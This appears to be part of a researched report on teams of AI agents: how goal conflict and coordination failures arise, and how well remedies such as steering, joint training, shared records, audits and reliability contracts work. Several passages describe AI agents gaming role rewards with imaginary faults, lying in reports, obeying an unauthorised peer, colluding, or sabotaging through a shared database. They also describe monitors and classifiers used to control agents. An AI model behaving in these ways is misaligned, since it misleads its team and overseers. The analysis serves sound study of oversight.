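Without training, the supervisor lowered the team's average score by 1.04 points when it intervened on about a quarter of the turns. Steering at every handoff lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. A supervisor that keeps sending work back causes much the same trouble as an over-strict critic. After training, steering at every handoff raised the score by 5.34 points, and the team took 11.9 turns.

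The benefit depended on the type of question. The score rose by 18.1 points on one set of questions that require linking several facts, but fell by 3.5 and 2.8 points on two sets of simpler questions. The average gives a set of 125 questions the same weight as sets of 1,000. If every question counts equally, the gain is about 3.8 points.

The scores don't show how much of this gain came from resolving goal conflict. In some runs, the steering agent may have overruled a verifier that was too strict. In others, it may have told a searcher about a missing fact, which would fix only a coordination failure. Researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether steering helps most when the verifier is strictest.

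### Training the whole team on one reward

Shen and colleagues left the search agents unchanged, partly because training on long runs is expensive and can make a model too specialized. Other researchers train a team's agents together and reward them for the joint result. This could remove the cause of a conflict, but each agent then needs a training signal that reflects its own contribution.

A common way to train a language model is to generate several answers to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. This is hard to apply to teams because, by the second round, a programmer agent responds to different messages in different runs, so comparing its answers across runs is unfair. In *Stronger-MAS* (2026), Yujie Zhao and colleagues solved this by generating several candidate messages from the same agent at the same point and comparing only those. Each agent's reward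 combined the team's result with a score for its own role.

Small Qwen3 models trained this way solved 96.0% to 99.5% of long planning puzzles, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. The gains in programming and mathematics were much smaller. These results are good evidence that joint training can improve a team, but not that it removes goal conflict, because agents could also improve by learning to write clearer messages.

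Scoring each role separately can bring conflict back. Suppose a team earns 1 for a correct report and its critic earns an extra 0.2 for each fault it reports. The critic gains from reporting an imaginary fault whenever this lowers the chance of a correct report by less than 20 percentage points. A reward based only on the final result avoids this, as long as an independent grader judges it.

Shared rewards might also teach agents to defer too readily. Suppose an orchestrator is right in 80% of its disagreements with a worker. If the worker can't tell when the orchestrator is wrong, it will get the most reward by always obeying. The habit could persist when the instruction comes from an agent with no authority, which might explain why the OpenAI agent obeyed a peer's "GO". Zhao and colleagues measured task success but didn't measure resistance to bad instructions. Developers could train teams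 on some runs in which the orchestrator is wrong and a worker has the evidence to prove it, then test whether the worker objects.

### One shared context or several separate ones

A simpler way to prevent misunderstandings is to give every agent the same information, or to use only one agent. In June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for using one agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In its example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one subagent makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird that doesn't match it, and a third has to combine them. Each action depends on small, unstated decisions, so agents that can't see one another's work make incompatible choices. Cognition recommended a single agent with one continuous history, which a second model could condense when it grew too long.

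Anthropic described a team of agents the same month in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided research questions among subagents running Sonnet 4. The team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. Anthropic wrote that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. The extra computation may therefore explain much of the gain.

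Early versions of that system had problems like those in Cognition's example. When the lead gave only brief instructions, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. To solve this, Anthropic gave each subagent a clear objective, an output format, advice on sources and explicit limits to its task. Anthropic also thought that teams were less suited to work with many dependencies, including most programming. The two companies therefore disagreed less than the titles suggest, and the failures they described were all coordination failures.

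By late 2026, many designs combined the two approaches by giving each agent its own context and the team a shared record that any member could consult. Claude Code gained teams with a lead agent and parallel teammates in February (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). Wroblewski's *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026) reports advice from Clement Pang, who had spent six months building the orchestration system Intent. Pang recommended a written specification that agents can read, search and edit, along with a graph of which tasks block others. When a task is finished, Intent points out any new tasks this makes possible, because models often stop too early. People can also use such a record. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy in a workspace they share with agents.

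Pang also found that code reviewers not shown the discussion behind a change regularly noticed an option the original agent had never considered. This is one practitioner's experience, not a controlled result, but it fits the experiments in which agents gave in to a group. A designer could give a critic the requirements, the draft and the evidence, but not the writer's arguments for its choices.

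### From a special platform to a database

The largest tests of shared records come from two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Every step is written out in Lean, a formal language, so that a computer can check the proof line by line. Anthropic published the first complete version in September 2026, after dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days.

The agents lost track of the project in their first attempts, which supplied only about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the finished proof. They had also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that developed the Prove2Me platform. Prove2Me gave them a graph linking each statement to the simpler statements its proof relied on. The final proof used about 29,500 theorems.

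The project succeeded only after it moved to Prove2Me, but that doesn't show which part of the platform helped most, because Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and let agents search for existing results in ordinary language.

The later team of 1,000 agents used a general-purpose database instead of Prove2Me and had no direction from a researcher. Martin reports that it used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. This suggests that an ordinary shared record can be enough, but the second team also had the advantages of a newer model, 47 lemmas from the first proof, and a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. Anthropic did not report a run with the same model and materials but no database.

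When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. An observer could mistake these failures for a breakdown in teamwork. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved the problem.

As separate precautions against misbehavior, Anthropic gave the agents no internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a monitor review the agents' actions afterwards. These controls can limit the harm from agents that abandon their assigned goal, but they don't help a cooperative team agree on what to do next.

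### What a proof checker contributes

A proof checker avoids several problems that make critics unreliable. Its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident the writer sounds or what other agents think. It rejects faulty proofs, so a helper can't earn credit by pretending to have finished.

Accepted proofs can also be combined. If one agent proves statement A from B and C, and others prove B and C, then A is true, and nobody has to read all three proofs or trust the agents that wrote them. This only works if the reasoning isn't circular, because a proof of A from B and a proof of B from A could each pass separately without establishing either statement. Prove2Me checked proofs one at a time, so the first team's result still needed a separate check of the whole structure. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent explaining this to its human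 colleagues minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved.

The checker can't determine whether a statement is worth proving, or whether it expresses what its author meant. A team could prove thousands of true statements that don't help prove the theorem. It could also waste days on a false statement, because the checker can reject bad proofs but can't show that no proof exists. The agents therefore reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

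These reviewers made mistakes too. On the last day, one approved a false statement, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. The same day, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found two mistakes and decided to post a correction. It helped that the agents could settle such disputes by calculation, which gave them less reason to defer to a confident agent.

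The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic also had two external checkers examine its long proof, which protects against any bug in Lean that they don't share.

In mathematics, the agents also had a plan to follow. The first team's proof followed a detailed exposition from 1995, according to *FLT* (2026) on Xena, a blog about Lean. The team's goal was equally clear, because a program could compare the final statement with the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

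The bus-lane report has no such checker. A program can confirm that the total equals the sum of the cited bills and that each bill appears in a city document, but not that the searchers found every bill or that the report answers what the user wanted to know. Software falls in between, because tests can catch many errors but may not cover everything the user cares about. The success of 1,000 agents on a proof is therefore weak evidence that a team of that size would keep to its goal in a task without a reliable checker.

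### Rules for what counts as evidence

Many tasks can be checked only in part. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared using such partial checks with using a better model. In the paper, an institution is a set of rules outside the agents that determine who sees and reports what, which reports count as evidence, how the shared record changes, and how the final decision-maker sees that record.

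In one puzzle, 16 cards each gave a clue about which of 12 answers was correct. Each worker copied its cards into a standard form, a program compared the copies with the originals, and the valid ones went into a shared table. Accuracy depended on how many of the decisive clues reached the table:

| Cards given to workers | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, two cards each | 36% | 26% |
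| Three workers, four cards each | 76% | 96% |
| Four workers, four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

When the clues were complete, an 8-billion-parameter model with the table beat a 70-billion-parameter model without it by 58 percentage points, although both made five calls. The larger model was better at reasoning but couldn't use the clues because they were never brought together in one place. Routing the information properly fixes this coordination failure.

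Other experiments tested what the rules should check. Han altered one report so that it had the correct format but misstated a clue. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher when reports were compared with the original record than when only their format was checked. To test whether the extra structure caused the gains, Han also ran versions with the same workflow but a useless signal. For example, if a rule adds 40 points with a real signal and 10 with a useless one, only the 30-point difference counts as evidence for the rule.

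A shared record that agents keep up to date helped less consistently. With the same kind of control, the effects were 15, 15 and 30 percentage points for three models, and only the 30-point effect was clearly different from zero. Han also found that institutions lose their advantage when a stronger model can organize the information by itself.

One of Han's experiments deals directly with goal conflict. Some simulated agents could gain by reporting a private choice instead of what they had observed. The experiment varied how often an auditor inspected reports, whether an inspection could reveal a false one, and how severe the penalty was. In a simple version, an agent gains *g* by lying, an auditor inspects its report with probability *a* and detects the lie with probability *c*, and the penalty is *s*. Honesty pays if

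*acs* > *g*

If the gain is 1 and the auditor inspects half the reports and detects 80% of the lies in them, the penalty must be above 2.5. If the auditor can't detect any lies, no penalty is large enough.

Audits work best for claims that leave a record. An auditor can check whether a searcher opened a document, but may be unable to check whether it tried hard enough to find another. The main experiment used simulated agents, so it doesn't show that language models would respond to penalties in the same way. A scaffold would also need a penalty that affects the model's behavior, such as a lower reward in training. Without one, the scaffold can still protect the team by giving less weight to reports from an agent that has lied before.

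### Guarantees when agents fail together

Even a good remedy leaves some failures, and an operator needs to know how common they are. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a contract that a program can enforce. The contract contains conditions that must hold at the start, rules for the agent's behaviour, limits on tools and spending, and instructions for recovering from minor violations. Breaking a hard rule once is a breach, but the agent can break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps.

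The usual way to calculate a team's reliability from these contracts is to multiply its members' success rates, which assumes that the members fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed.

If two agents each fail in 20% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail in 4% of tasks. With 90% overlap, both fail in about 19%, so a second copy is almost useless as a backup. If a task requires both agents to succeed, the overlap lowers the failure rate from 36% to about 21%.

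Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since a faulty message makes the next agent more likely to fail. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap in all six comparisons, which suggests that shared weaknesses also contribute. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

A guarantee of team reliability that assumes nothing about how agents' failures are related is safe but often uninformative. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, each could fail in a different quarter of cases, so the guaranteed rate at which all four succeed is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together, allowing for sampling error, and finding the lowest reliability consistent with the measurements.

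If three agents each succeed 80% of the time, all three are guaranteed to succeed together at least 40% of the time. If measurements also show that each pair succeeds together 78% of the time, that minimum rises to 0.78 + 0.78 − 0.80 = 76%. In data from a team with four stages, increasing the number of such measurements from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%.

The guarantee applies only to tasks like those the researchers measured. It could fail if agents behave differently once they are in use, or if a critic and a writer start to collude. It doesn't depend on why agents fail, so a goal conflict and a plain mistake count the same if they break the same rule. An operator can use the calculation to spot an unreliable team, but still has to find and fix the cause.

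### Which remedies address goal conflict

The best-supported remedies mostly improve coordination or limit what agents can do. The table ranks the main remedies, including some from earlier experiments, by how strong the evidence is that they help teams of AI agents.

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect on goal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that a program enforces | Controlled tests, including Heng's cap on commands and the rule that agents must read messages before ordering | Restricts harmful actions but leaves objectives unchanged |
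| Delivering missing facts and checking reports against their source | Han's controlled puzzles, with tests that broke the signal | Mainly fixes coordination, but can expose false reports |
| Changing a component's reward or priorities | The bonus for sharing in the exchange game and the same-day rule in the clinic | Addresses it directly |
| A trained steering agent | Seven sets of questions, but only search tasks and small models | Could help, but not measured separately |
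| Training a team on a shared reward | Large gains on puzzles and smaller ones in programming and mathematics | Could align objectives, but might also encourage deference |
| A shared task graph or database | Accounts of large projects, without a controlled comparison | Fixes coordination only |
| Audits with penalties | Mainly simulated agents | Addresses it directly if an audit can detect violations |

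The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows are close. Changing a component's reward ranks above steering because it has worked in two very different settings, although in both the change also reminded the agents of what mattered. Steering has been tested on far more questions, but its benefits may depend on the supervisor being a stronger model.

It is less clear whether several other remedies resolve goal conflict. Central verification and appointing a lead each helped in some tests but not in others. The repairs to ChatDev may have fixed either the agents' goals or the information they had. Weighting components by their past reliability has not yet been fairly tested in a team of agents.

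Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Most of the trials above used the first kind of team or gave the members compatible goals. A method that worked in those trials could fail in a team whose members have incompatible goals. For example, a shared database helps cooperating agents avoid duplicating work, but a saboteur could use it to find which files to change.
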